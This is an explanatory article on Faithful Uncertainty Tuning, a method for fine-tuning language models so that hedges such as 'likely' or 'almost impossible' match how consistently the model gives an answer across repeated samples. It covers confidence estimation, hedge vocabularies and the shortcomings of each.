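# Fine-tuning language models to hedge answers according to how consistently they give them

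## The mismatch between how sure a model sounds and how consistently it answers

A large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question more than once, but it tends to state each one as plain fact. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to train models to hedge when they should. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), a method from late 2025, bases the hedging on how often the model's answers agree with one another. It is meant to change how sure the model sounds without changing its answers.

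*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FUT, illustrates the problem with the question "Who pushed Big Bird?" Suppose a model is asked this in ten separate conversations and blames Elmo five times, Grover three times and Oscar twice (the counts are invented), always in the form "Grover pushed Big Bird." Anyone who read all ten replies would see that the model has no settled answer. But a user normally reads only one, and if it blames Grover, nothing in its wording shows that seven of the ten replies named someone else.

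### Where the different answers come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So for any question, a model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses.

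Many of those responses differ in wording but mean the same thing, such as "Elmo did it" and "It was Elmo". A claim with many paraphrases may therefore have a low probability in each wording even when the wordings together account for most of the probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) made this point about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. Adding up the responses that share a meaning, ignoring any hedges in them, gives the *answer distribution*, which in the example is roughly a half for Elmo, three tenths for Grover and a fifth for Oscar.

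The answers a user sees depend on how tokens are selected. Unbiased sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, so over many repetitions the frequencies of the answers approach the answer distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it normally returns the same text every time. A person who put the Big Bird question to a greedily decoded model ten times might get Elmo ten times and conclude that the model knows the answer, even though sampling would reveal the spread in the model's probabilities.

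Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its weights to make similar text more probable. These adjustments can affect the model's answers as well as its tone, for example by shifting probability from one answer, Elmo, to another, Grover, so a claim that fine-tuning changed only the phrasing needs checking.

### Confidence, decisiveness and faithfulness

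The vocabulary for describing the mismatch comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). The paper treats a response as a series of assertions, or single claims. Each assertion may have a hedge, a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is. The paper's example is a reply that states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Only the second of these two assertions has a hedge.

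*Confidence* here means the share of the model's other sampled answers to the same question that do not contradict the assertion. For one of the Elmo replies, four of the other nine answers also name Elmo and five name someone else, so the confidence is 4/9, or about 0.44. For an Oscar reply, it is 1/9. The model does not report this number and may never produce any text about its own certainty.

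*Decisiveness* is the probability, again from 0 to 1, that a reader would give to an assertion being true based only on its phrasing. A bare "Elmo pushed Big Bird" scores near 1, and "possibly Elmo" scores around the middle. Readers seem to treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people played a trivia game about obscure capital cities. They saw only the opening words of an AI agent's reply and chose either to rely on it or to look the answer up later. They relied on replies that began with a marker of certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements about as often. When the opening words expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The group was small and the subject narrow, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

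*Faithfulness* is the match between decisiveness and confidence. The bare Elmo reply has a decisiveness of about 1 but a confidence of 0.44. Adding "possibly" would close most of that gap. Needless hedging is also unfaithful. If all ten replies had named Elmo, "possibly Elmo" would understate how consistently the model gave that answer.

### A consistent answer can be wrong

This mismatch between how sure a model sounds and how consistently it answers does not depend on the truth about Big Bird. *Calibration*, the older standard for expressed uncertainty, requires, for example, that 90% of the answers a model marks as 90% certain be correct.

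Yona and colleagues use a thought experiment to distinguish faithfulness from calibration. A model trained on conspiracy channels learns a false claim so thoroughly that it repeats it every time. Its confidence is 1, so faithfulness requires it to state the claim without hedging. Calibration may require a heavy hedge, since claims of that sort are mostly false. They count this against calibration because the hedge would misrepresent the model's confidence. That is a defensible account of honesty, but it is worse for the person asking, who presumably wanted to learn about the world and gets a falsehood without any warning.

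The case for faithfulness rests partly on what models can do. Calibrating hedges to individual answers requires a model to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and models do this poorly where hedges matter most. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help users decide which answers to check. Faithfulness only requires hedges to match the model's own probabilities, which are in principle available. Under this reading, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. The model can still make confident errors, which the paper calls "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can remove. However, few users are likely to take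 "I am confident" as a prediction of what the model would answer next time.

### What models do without special training

Yona and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemini (Nano, Pro and Ultra) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They took 932 questions each from PopQA and Natural Questions. PopQA contains questions generated from the Wikidata database, such as who wrote or directed a little-known film, while Natural Questions contains real user queries. They tried to exclude ambiguous questions so that varied answers would reflect gaps in what the model had learned rather than different readings of the question.

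The researchers tested each model with four prompts. The first asked for a complete answer in at most one sentence. The second told the model to give a less specific answer if it was unsure of the details. The other two asked the model to hedge, one by instruction alone and one with four worked examples that the researchers had built from that model's own certain and uncertain answers. The researchers used greedy decoding to generate the answer they evaluated, and estimated the model's confidence from 20 further samples. Gemini Ultra extracted the assertions, rated their decisiveness and looked for contradictions. It was also one of the models tested, so it judged its own answers as well as those of other models. But on 100 examples, the confidence values it produced correlated at 0.97 with values based on the researchers' own labels.

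Under the plain prompt, no model hedged. Yet on PopQA even the most consistent model had an average confidence of only about 0.8, meaning that around a fifth of its further samples contradicted the answer it gave. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar pattern in nine models from 2023, which expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of their answers to multiple-choice questions when not prompted to do so. They attribute this partly to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training uses human preferences between pairs of texts, and the raters tended to prefer texts without expressions of doubt.

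Both hedging prompts helped a little and made answers somewhat less decisive on average, but the hedges were only weakly related to confidence. Models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging. Refusals also rose from 1% of questions under the plain prompt to 10% under the prompt that only instructed models to hedge. The scores exclude refused questions.

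Prompting a model to hedge may also change its answer. Asked who produced the film *No Clue*, a model named Carl Bessai under the plain prompt and named him again, adding "I'm not certain", under the prompt with worked examples. For *The Dress*, however, the screenwriter changed from Harold Pinter to "probably Alex van Warmerdam". In at least four of the paper's ten randomly chosen pairs of answers, the model gives a different name when it hedges, though ten pairs is a small sample.

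The mismatch persists in newer models. A model's hedges could still be informative if it used each one at a consistent level of confidence, even if that level differed from ordinary usage. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by averaging each model's confidence over the sentences containing a given hedge. The averages for different hedges were close together and changed between tasks. For GPT-5, a hedge's average on one dataset differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from that dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. The ranking of hedges appeared more stable across tasks, but this depended on including sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the rank correlation for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B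 fell from 0.88 to 0.27, which shows that most of the apparent order came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in models that write out long working before they answer. Training for reasoning did not by itself improve faithfulness, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly did not help these. They also measured confidence in three ways, and the measures disagreed. For the model QwQ-32B on HLE, a set of expert-level questions, average confidence was 0.82 from a method that uses the model's internal activations, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from repeated sampling. Agreement between samples is therefore one of several measures of a model's internal confidence, and a hedge that matches it may not match the others.

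### From correctness to consistency

The first attempts to train a model's tone directly used correctness as the target. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) worked with BlenderBot, a chatbot that got about 5% of trivia questions right but sounded confident on 29% of them. They trained a separate predictor to estimate whether a reply was correct, and trained the chatbot to phrase its replies according to a signal for high or low certainty. Even in this early work, changing the tone without changing the answer was a recognised difficulty. When told to sound confident, the first version of the chatbot kept only 57% of the originally correct answers correct. A second version, which also received the original reply as input, kept 88%.

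Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's answers fixed and fine-tuned the model to append a level of confidence. Their labels came from GPT-3's accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem. They acknowledged that "10 × 10 = 100" could receive a low-confidence label because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) instead matched hedges to the model's own estimate that each individual answer was right. According to Eikema and colleagues, other groups were already using disagreement between samples as a training signal in 2024, though they still wanted hedges to track correctness. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), published a month before FUT, also uses this disagreement. It sorts a model's uncertainty into five levels, has a stronger model such as GPT-5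 write responses at those levels, and fine-tunes the original model on them. FUT was therefore not the only method to derive hedges from agreement between samples. It is more distinctive in aiming to keep the model's distribution of answers unchanged after fine-tuning.

Eikema and colleagues leave correctness to the model's earlier training and aim only to match the wording to the model's existing distribution of answers. They draw a response to a question by unbiased sampling, split it into assertions, and estimate the confidence of each assertion by comparing it with the other responses sampled for that question. They then choose a hedge to match each assertion's confidence and combine the hedged assertions into a new response. They do this for ten responses to each of several thousand questions and fine-tune the model on the results, without supplying any correct answers. Applied to the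 ten Big Bird replies, the procedure would produce five training examples in which it is "possible" that Elmo did it, three in which Grover is "unlikely" and two in which Oscar is "almost impossible", leaving the names in the same proportions as before.

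## Estimating confidence from repeated samples

Each hedge in FUT's training data depends on the model's confidence in the answer it accompanies. FUT can't compute this confidence directly, because the model assigns probabilities to exact wordings and there are far too many wordings to go through. It therefore estimates the confidence from a small sample of the model's answers.

### The calculation

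For each training question, Eikema and colleagues prompt the model for a brief, one-sentence answer and draw ten responses by unbiased sampling. At least 98% of these responses make only one claim, so they treat each training response as a single assertion instead of splitting it.

A natural language inference (NLI) model then compares each answer with the other nine. NLI is the task of deciding how two texts relate. One text may entail the other, meaning that if the first is true the second must be too. It may contradict the other, or it may do neither, which is called "neutral". FUT uses DeBERTa Large, a Microsoft model fine-tuned for this task. Only contradictions lower an answer's confidence, so entailment and neutral both count as agreement. For an assertion *a*, the estimate is:

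C(*a*) = 1 − (number of the other nine responses that contradict *a*) / 9

Five of the ten Big Bird replies are for Elmo, three for Grover and two for Oscar, so this again gives 4/9 for Elmo and 1/9 for Oscar. Grover gets 2/9, because each Grover reply contradicts seven of the other nine.

The method scores each of the ten responses to a question by comparing it with the other nine. Drawing nine new comparisons for every answer would take 100 responses per question. Because the responses are reused, all five "Elmo" replies receive the same confidence estimate. If a batch happens to contain too many "Elmo" replies, they all get hedges that express too much confidence.

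The estimate also depends on the NLI model's accuracy. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used a DeBERTa classifier to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. They first joined each answer to its question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and so cannot entail anything. When they labelled 300 responses by hand, they found the classifier was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, whose questions are about a given passage. Eikema and colleagues manually checked the GPT-5 judge they used for evaluation, but they report no such check of DeBERTa's contradiction labels.

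Even a low error rate matters when confidence is near 1. Suppose the classifier wrongly labeled 5% of agreeing pairs as contradictory, and its errors were independent. An answer shared by all ten responses would then get a confidence of 1 only 63% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on particular wordings, so they would badly distort confidence on some questions and leave many others unaffected.

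### Leaving the answer out of its own comparison

Comparing an answer with itself would guarantee one agreement. If each fresh response has probability *p* of agreeing with the answer, then comparing the answer with itself and nine fresh responses gives an expected estimate of (1 + 9*p*)/10, which is too high by (1 − *p*)/10. This error is negligible for an answer the model nearly always gives and largest for a rare one.

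Suppose a model, asked who directed an obscure film, spreads its probability evenly over a thousand names. Ten sampled responses will usually contain ten different names. If the confidence in each answer is the share of all ten responses that give the same name, each answer gets 0.1, a hundred times the true value of 0.001. Comparing each answer only with the other nine gives 0, which is much closer.

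Counting the answer being scored would make the estimates too high on average, even though in the Big Bird example it would give the observed frequencies of 5/10, 3/10 and 2/10. The 2/10 would be a fair estimate if someone had decided beforehand to measure how often the model answers Oscar, but FUT scores Oscar only because it turned up, which guarantees it at least one response. The corrected estimate for Elmo, 4/9, is consistent with a true probability of a half. Batches with more Elmos have more Elmo replies to score, each with a higher estimate, so the average over all Elmo replies from many batches is exactly a half.

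Yona and colleagues scored a greedily decoded answer against 20 separate samples, so they didn't need to leave anything out. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a framework for detecting false statements in model output, deliberately includes the response under test. It counts words across the sampled responses, adds the response's own words to smooth the counts, and looks for unusual wording. A slight upward bias matters less there than in FUT, where the estimate represents an actual proportion and determines which hedge the model learns.

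### The noise in nine comparisons

Leaving the answer out of the samples it is compared with makes the estimate right on average, but a single estimate can still be well off. With nine comparisons, it can take only ten values (0, 1/9, 2/9, and so on up to 1). FUT divides the scale into nine ranges, each with its own hedge. For example, "possible" covers 0.40 to 0.55 and "likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70.

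Take an answer whose true agreement is 0.5, so that the correct hedge is "possible". The nine comparisons then behave like nine tosses of a fair coin, and the binomial formula gives the chance of each result. Only 24.6% of estimates fall in the "possible" range, while 41.0% fall in "likely". Another 25.4% fall below "possible" and 9.0% above "likely". (These percentages are a calculation made for this example, assuming a perfect NLI model. They are not results from Eikema and colleagues' experiments.)

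The tilt towards "likely" comes from placing the boundary at 0.55. This puts 5/9 (0.556) in the "likely" range along with 6/9, and leaves 4/9 (0.444) as the only available value in the "possible" range. By the same formula, "possible" is the most frequent label only when true agreement is between 0.400 and about 0.407. Moving the boundary to 0.56 would put 49.2% of the estimates in "possible" and 16.4% in "likely". Training on thousands of questions may average out some of the random noise, but it won't remove a tilt that affects every answer with about this level of agreement.

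Increasing the number of comparisons from 20 to 100 would raise the share of estimates that land in the right range from 49.7% to about 84%. Most of the added computation would go into generating the extra responses. In the experiments reported in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), the NLI model accounted for less than 1% of the computation.

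There is some evidence that small samples are enough when agreement is used to predict whether answers are correct. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples often sufficed, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that going from 10 samples to 100 barely improved calibration for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. But a model that repeats the same mistake every time will look as certain after 100 samples as after 10, so a plateau in predicting correctness is weak evidence of how precisely 10 samples measure agreement. FUT needs that precision because it turns the measured agreement into words.

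Extra samples also do little to separate the answers a model gives almost every time. In the same experiment, 27% of question pairs had exactly the same confidence with 10 samples, and 17% still did with 100.

### What counts as agreement

FUT counts two answers as agreeing unless they contradict each other. A stricter rule would require them to mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues use the stricter rule to calculate *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. They put two responses in the same cluster if each entails the other, add up the probabilities within each cluster, and compute the entropy of the result:

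SE = −Σ p(*c*) log p(*c*), summed over the clusters *c*

In one example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

Semantic entropy is a single score for the whole question, so all ten Big Bird replies would share it and it could not justify a firmer hedge for Elmo than for Oscar. The clusters could be used to score each answer separately, with the share of the other responses in its cluster as its confidence. Yona and colleagues considered entailment in both directions but rejected it as too strict for answers that differ in detail. If a model says "Honolulu, Hawaii" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half, the responses split evenly into two clusters even though the answers don't conflict. Such splits are common because models often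 add detail nobody asked for.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report an example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some responses gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The clustering put these in separate groups, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as arbitrary. Under FUT's rule, all the responses would have counted as agreeing.

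Counting responses as agreeing whenever they don't contradict each other also causes a problem. Suppose ten responses to a question about someone's birthplace say "Hawaii" four times, "Honolulu" three times and "Hilo", another town in Hawaii, three times. The table compares three ways of scoring them, each as a share of the other nine.

| Answer | Responses that do not contradict it | Responses that mean the same | Responses that entail it |
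|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii (4 times) | 9/9 | 3/9 | 9/9 |
| Honolulu (3 times) | 6/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Hilo (3 times) | 6/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

Under FUT's rule, Honolulu and Hilo each get a confidence of 0.67 and the hedge "likely", though they cannot both be the birthplace. The four vague answers count in favour of both towns. Requiring responses to have the same meaning avoids this but makes Hawaii look doubtful, even though all ten responses support it. Counting only the responses that entail an answer gives the most sensible values here. It would do worse if the model alternated between "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and never named another town, because every "Hawaii" would then count against Honolulu. Each rule treats an omitted detail as either agreement or disagreement, and neither treatment is always right.

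This may not matter much for the questions FUT trains on, which come from PopQA. In the PopQA evaluation set, about 84% of questions ask for a person, 8% for a city of birth and 8% for an occupation. Two different names usually contradict each other, though not always, since a film can have two producers. Two occupations, such as "actor" and "singer", may both be true of the same person. The prompts that Yona and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues give their evaluation judges include examples of how to treat such cases. They count "right winger" and "striker" as contradictory answers about David Beckham's usual position, although a footballer could play both. DeBERTa receives no such examples when it labels the training data.

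Refusals cause a similar problem. Under both evaluation prompts, the judge is meant to return "no contradiction" when a response avoids the question. If a model names Beckham as a club's top scorer twice, names Wayne Rooney twice and declines to answer six times, then for each Beckham answer, one other response agrees, two contradict it and six decline. Its confidence is therefore 7/9 and the matching hedge is "quite likely", even though only one of the three other responses that name someone agrees. DeBERTa would probably label most refusals neutral, with the same effect on the training data. The distortion is small where refusals are rare, as they were under Yona and colleagues' plain prompt, but it would be serious for a model that often declines.

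### Ambiguous questions and temperature

Answers may also differ because the question has more than one reading. Yona and colleagues give the example of asking when the first *Harry Potter* film came out, where the answer depends on whether the person means the global premiere. A model that gave the premiere date half the time and a national release date the other half could be right every time, yet each answer would have a confidence of about a half. Hedging both with "possible" would wrongly suggest that the model lacks the facts. A more useful reply would state which date it is giving. (Kuhn and colleagues call uncertainty that lies in the data *aleatoric* and uncertainty from missing information *epistemic*. Yona and colleagues use the two labels the other way round.)

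Researchers can reduce the problem by removing ambiguous questions. For Natural Questions, Yona and colleagues used a subset that earlier researchers had labeled unambiguous. For PopQA, they used rules of thumb, such as keeping only six types of question and requiring a single correct answer in the dataset, which they acknowledge may be imperfect. One of their examples is the PopQA question "Who was the producer of Right Now?", to which a model replied that several songs and projects have that title. Eikema and colleagues used the same filters to select their 5,654 training questions, so some of FUT's hedges probably reflect ambiguous titles.

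Confidence also depends on the sampling *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied the responses are. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities as they are, a lower one shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a higher one evens them out. If a single token decides the culprit in the Big Bird example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. This raises Elmo's probability from 0.5 to 0.66, which is enough to change the hedge from "possible" to "likely" even though the model is the same. Doubling the temperature instead lowers Elmo's probability to 0.42.

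Unbiased sampling requires a temperature of 1 and rules out common methods that discard improbable tokens. The resulting hedges describe the model's full distribution of answers, so a user who runs the model at a low temperature will see less variation than the hedges imply.

Published findings appear to conflict on how much the sampling method matters. Kuhn and colleagues report that temperature can have a significant effect, while Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details. Both groups were mainly testing whether semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, which depends on how the scores rank the answers. A change that raises or lowers every score together can leave that ranking intact, but it would still change FUT's hedges, which depend on the level of each score.

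### Responses that make several claims

For longer responses, the method has to estimate confidence in each claim separately. Yona and colleagues' general scheme also splits the sampled responses into assertions. Eikema and colleagues' evaluation instead compares each assertion with the full text of every sample and counts a contradiction if any statement in the sample conflicts with it. This is simpler than splitting the samples and makes little difference when nearly every response contains one claim.

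The treatment of omissions matters far more in a long text. Ten short biographies of the same person may cover different parts of their life. If one invents a prize and the other nine never mention prizes, nothing contradicts the claim, so its confidence is 1. FUT would then attach its most confident wording to a claim the model made only once. Eikema and colleagues tested only question answering, and they say longer texts will need careful choices about how to divide claims and hedge them.

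Two existing methods avoid treating omissions as support. For biographies, Wang and Stengel-Eskin sample several versions and measure how strongly each one entails the claim, so omissions count against it. Farquhar and colleagues ask about each claim directly. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, took 150 factual claims from the biographies, and generated questions that each claim could answer. The model answered each question three more times, and they calculated semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it requires several extra rounds of generation for every claim.

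Confidence is harder still to estimate for a written chain of reasoning, because each step depends on the ones before it. Two attempts at the same problem may take different routes and have no matching steps to compare. For each step they check, Gani and colleagues keep the earlier steps fixed, sample ten continuations, and measure how many are consistent with the step the model originally wrote. They check at most 20 steps per response, which can mean 200 continuations. Because this measures only whether a step is stable given the earlier ones, steps that follow an early mistake could still get high confidence if the model reliably draws the same conclusions from it.

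## Choosing the hedge and placing it in the answer

Once an answer has a confidence estimate, FUT looks up a phrase in a fixed table and adds it to the answer. The table below lists the phrases that Eikema and colleagues use, and its last column gives a second set they also tested. The counts follow from FUT's nine comparisons per answer.

| Confidence | Other responses that do not contradict the answer (of nine) | Main hedge | Alternative hedge |
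|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 0 | impossible | highly improbable |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 1 | almost impossible | improbable |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 2 | unlikely | doubtful |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 3 | somewhat doubtful | uncertain |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | 4 | possible | maybe |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 5 or 6 | likely | reasonably possible |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 7 | quite likely | good chance |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 8 | very likely | highly probable |
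| 0.90 to 1 | 9 | certain | definite |

FUT calls a training answer "certain" only if none of the other nine responses contradicts it, and "impossible" only if all nine do.

### Where the phrases come from

All eighteen phrases are among the 35 covered by *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 in which people gave numerical values for phrases such as "likely". Vogel and colleagues averaged the values for each phrase that at least four of the studies had covered. The averages rise fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". The widest gap between neighbouring phrases is between "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%, and FUT's boundary at 0.55 falls inside it.

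These averages are a reasonable starting point, but they are less reliable than they look. For 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies' estimates differed by more than chance would explain. About half of the studies used students as participants, and only one used patients. About half also presented the phrases in a neutral context, whereas a FUT user reads them in an answer to a real question.

The value for "impossible" is especially uncertain. It comes from five studies and has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0% to 14%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives "impossible" a value of exactly 0 in a larger table of 115 phrases, which draws partly on the same meta-analysis.

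### How differently people read the same phrase

Even a well-measured average probability for a hedge may be far from what a particular reader takes the hedge to mean. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which people's estimates for "likely" ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. That range touches five of FUT's nine steps, from "possible" to "certain".

"Possible" is worse, because people use and interpret it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). That average is within FUT's range of 0.40 to 0.55, but it may describe few readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a synthesis of 20 human studies that found two clusters of readings, one near zero and the other near 50%. A user in the lower cluster who reads "It is possible that Elmo pushed Big Bird" would think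 Elmo very unlikely to have done it, even though the model names him about half the time.

People are more consistent with themselves than with each other in how they interpret words like "likely". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that one person may always take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%, although context also affects how people read a phrase. Ulmer and colleagues report that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a common event. So "very likely" might suggest a higher probability for a common illness than for a rare one.

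Readers seem to understand the order of the phrases better than their values. In research that Vogel and colleagues describe, British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in a fairly stable order but gave them considerably different numbers. A FUT user may therefore understand that "very likely" is stronger than "possible" without knowing how much stronger. However, the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites findings that people sometimes reverse the order. It also reports that showing readers a table of intended meanings only slightly improved their interpretations, and a FUT user normally has no such table.

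Whole sentences raise the same difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* collected five crowd-worker ratings of how confident each of 10,000 sentences sounded. For each intended level of confidence, the researchers accepted ratings within one standard deviation of the average given by their most reliable workers. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings fell within these ranges. Some of the rest came from careless workers, so the figure exaggerates the disagreement among attentive readers. But the researchers also consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

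Models add to the variation by using hedges inconsistently. In Liu and Cohan's tests, the standard deviation of a hedge's average confidence across datasets was about 11% of the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 40% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. FUT's table gives the model a single convention to learn, but readers still interpret hedges by their own conventions.

### Two ways to add the phrase

Suppose one sampled response is "The director of *Anything Else* was Woody Allen" and eight of the other nine don't contradict it. Its confidence is 0.89, so the hedge is "very likely". Eikema and colleagues add the hedge in one of two ways.

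*Postfixing* appends a fixed phrase to the answer, as in "The director of *Anything Else* was Woody Allen. It is very likely." *Interweaving* has a second language model rewrite the sentence to include the hedge, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of *Anything Else*." Eikema and colleagues use a 12-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI for the rewriting.

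Postfixing takes almost no compute because a simple script can do it. Interweaving needs an extra model call for each response, which comes to 56,540 calls for ten responses to each of the 5,654 training questions. Even so, generating the training data for both methods took only 15 hours, and the fine-tuned model's answers need no rewriting when someone uses it.

The larger concern with interweaving is that the rewriter may change the answer. Postfixing leaves the original sentence intact, including the name Woody Allen. Mistral's model might replace him with a director it rates as more likely, or turn "It is almost impossible that he directed it" into "He almost certainly didn't direct it." Training on such examples would teach the original model something other than its own answers. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the content depends on the quality of the rewriting, but they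 don't report how often the rewrites failed to keep it. Interweaving also tends to put the hedge before the name, so the fine-tuned model has to generate the hedge first, which can affect the name that greedy decoding produces.

Postfixing is safer for the content but produces worse English, especially when confidence is low. "Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*. It is almost impossible." seems to state a fact and then retract it. A bare "It is impossible" could also sound like a complaint that the question has no answer. Eikema and colleagues found that interweaving led to more faithful models in their tests, and they suggest that hedges phrased naturally within a sentence may be easier to learn.

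Both methods tend to produce the same few sentence patterns. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, criticise FUT's templates as unnatural and repetitive. They train a model to give a confidence score for each sentence, then have another model rewrite the whole response with hedges that suit the scores and the intended audience. Human raters found the results more natural than FUT's in 98% of comparisons and more helpful in 95%. This is strong evidence that FUT's wording could be better, though it comes from the developers of the competing method. Their method also has to rewrite every answer the model gives, whereas FUT rewrites only the training data.

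### Changing the vocabulary

Eikema and colleagues could have drawn many other tables from the meta-analysis. To see how much the choice of phrases mattered, they trained OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the alternative phrases and the same confidence ranges. They also trained a version on data that switched at random between the two sets of phrases. They scored the models on PopQA with cMFG, which averages faithfulness over all levels of confidence. A perfect score is 1, and a model that never hedges gets about 0.5. Both new versions scored 0.80, against 0.78 for the version trained with the original phrases.

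The method evidently doesn't depend on a particular set of words. The gain of 0.02 is too small to show that the new phrases are better, particularly as Eikema and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, which would show how much the score varies by chance.

The result provides little evidence about whether people would understand both vocabularies equally well. GPT-5 judged how decisive each answer sounded, using a prompt with worked examples. When Eikema and colleagues changed the vocabulary, they also put the new phrases into those examples, which gave GPT-5 some guidance on what the phrases were supposed to mean. Ordinary readers would have to decide for themselves whether "reasonably possible" is stronger than "maybe".

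The two vocabularies are also alike at the low end, where the four lowest phrases in each cast doubt on the answer. These range from "impossible" to "somewhat doubtful" in one and from "highly improbable" to "uncertain" in the other. The experiment therefore didn't test low-confidence phrases that still put the answer forward.

### Hedges that sound like denials

When Eikema and colleagues asked their fine-tuned model who directed *Two of Us*, one of its sampled answers was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*." FUT treats this as the answer "Roger Michell" given with low confidence. But someone asking the question would probably take it as a denial and wonder why the model had mentioned Michell, since naming a person in reply to a "who" question normally means proposing that person.

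Such answers are common. On the PopQA evaluation questions, 54% of the interweaving model's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible". Adding "unlikely" and "somewhat doubtful" brings the share to 73%. For the postfixing model, the shares are 48% and 68%. A high share of low-confidence answers is expected because PopQA asks about many obscure films and books, but most replies still name someone while expressing doubt that the name is correct.

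Psychologists and linguists call this property of a phrase its *directionality*. "There is a chance that Michell directed it" draws attention to the possibility that he did, while "It is doubtful that Michell directed it" draws attention to the possibility that he didn't. Two phrases can point in opposite directions even when people give them similar numbers. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun studied this effect, as did Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford, who reviewed evidence in 2000 on how such phrases set a listener's perspective. Eikema and colleagues cite that review, but only to support the point that words are often more natural than numbers. Their table matches phrases to confidence by numerical value alone, so it doesn't account for direction.

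People also tend to be less precise when they put numbers on negative phrases. Petridis and colleagues describe this as an established finding, and Wintle, Fraser and colleagues replicated it in an online experiment with 924 participants (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019). The same pattern appears in a public survey reproduced in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), where people typically read "highly likely" as 90%, with a spread of about 8 points, and "highly unlikely" as 5%, with a spread of about 17. FUT divides the range below 0.40 into four steps, which may be finer than readers can distinguish.

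A reader who takes the answer as a denial is right in one respect. If the model's confidence in Michell is 0.11, a reader who concludes that Michell probably didn't direct the film has interpreted that confidence correctly, and the hedge meets FUT's standard. But the question was who did direct the film, and the reader has learned very little about that. If the model spreads its answers over dozens of names, an answer with a confidence of 0.11 may even be the one it gives most often, which a reader can't tell from "almost impossible".

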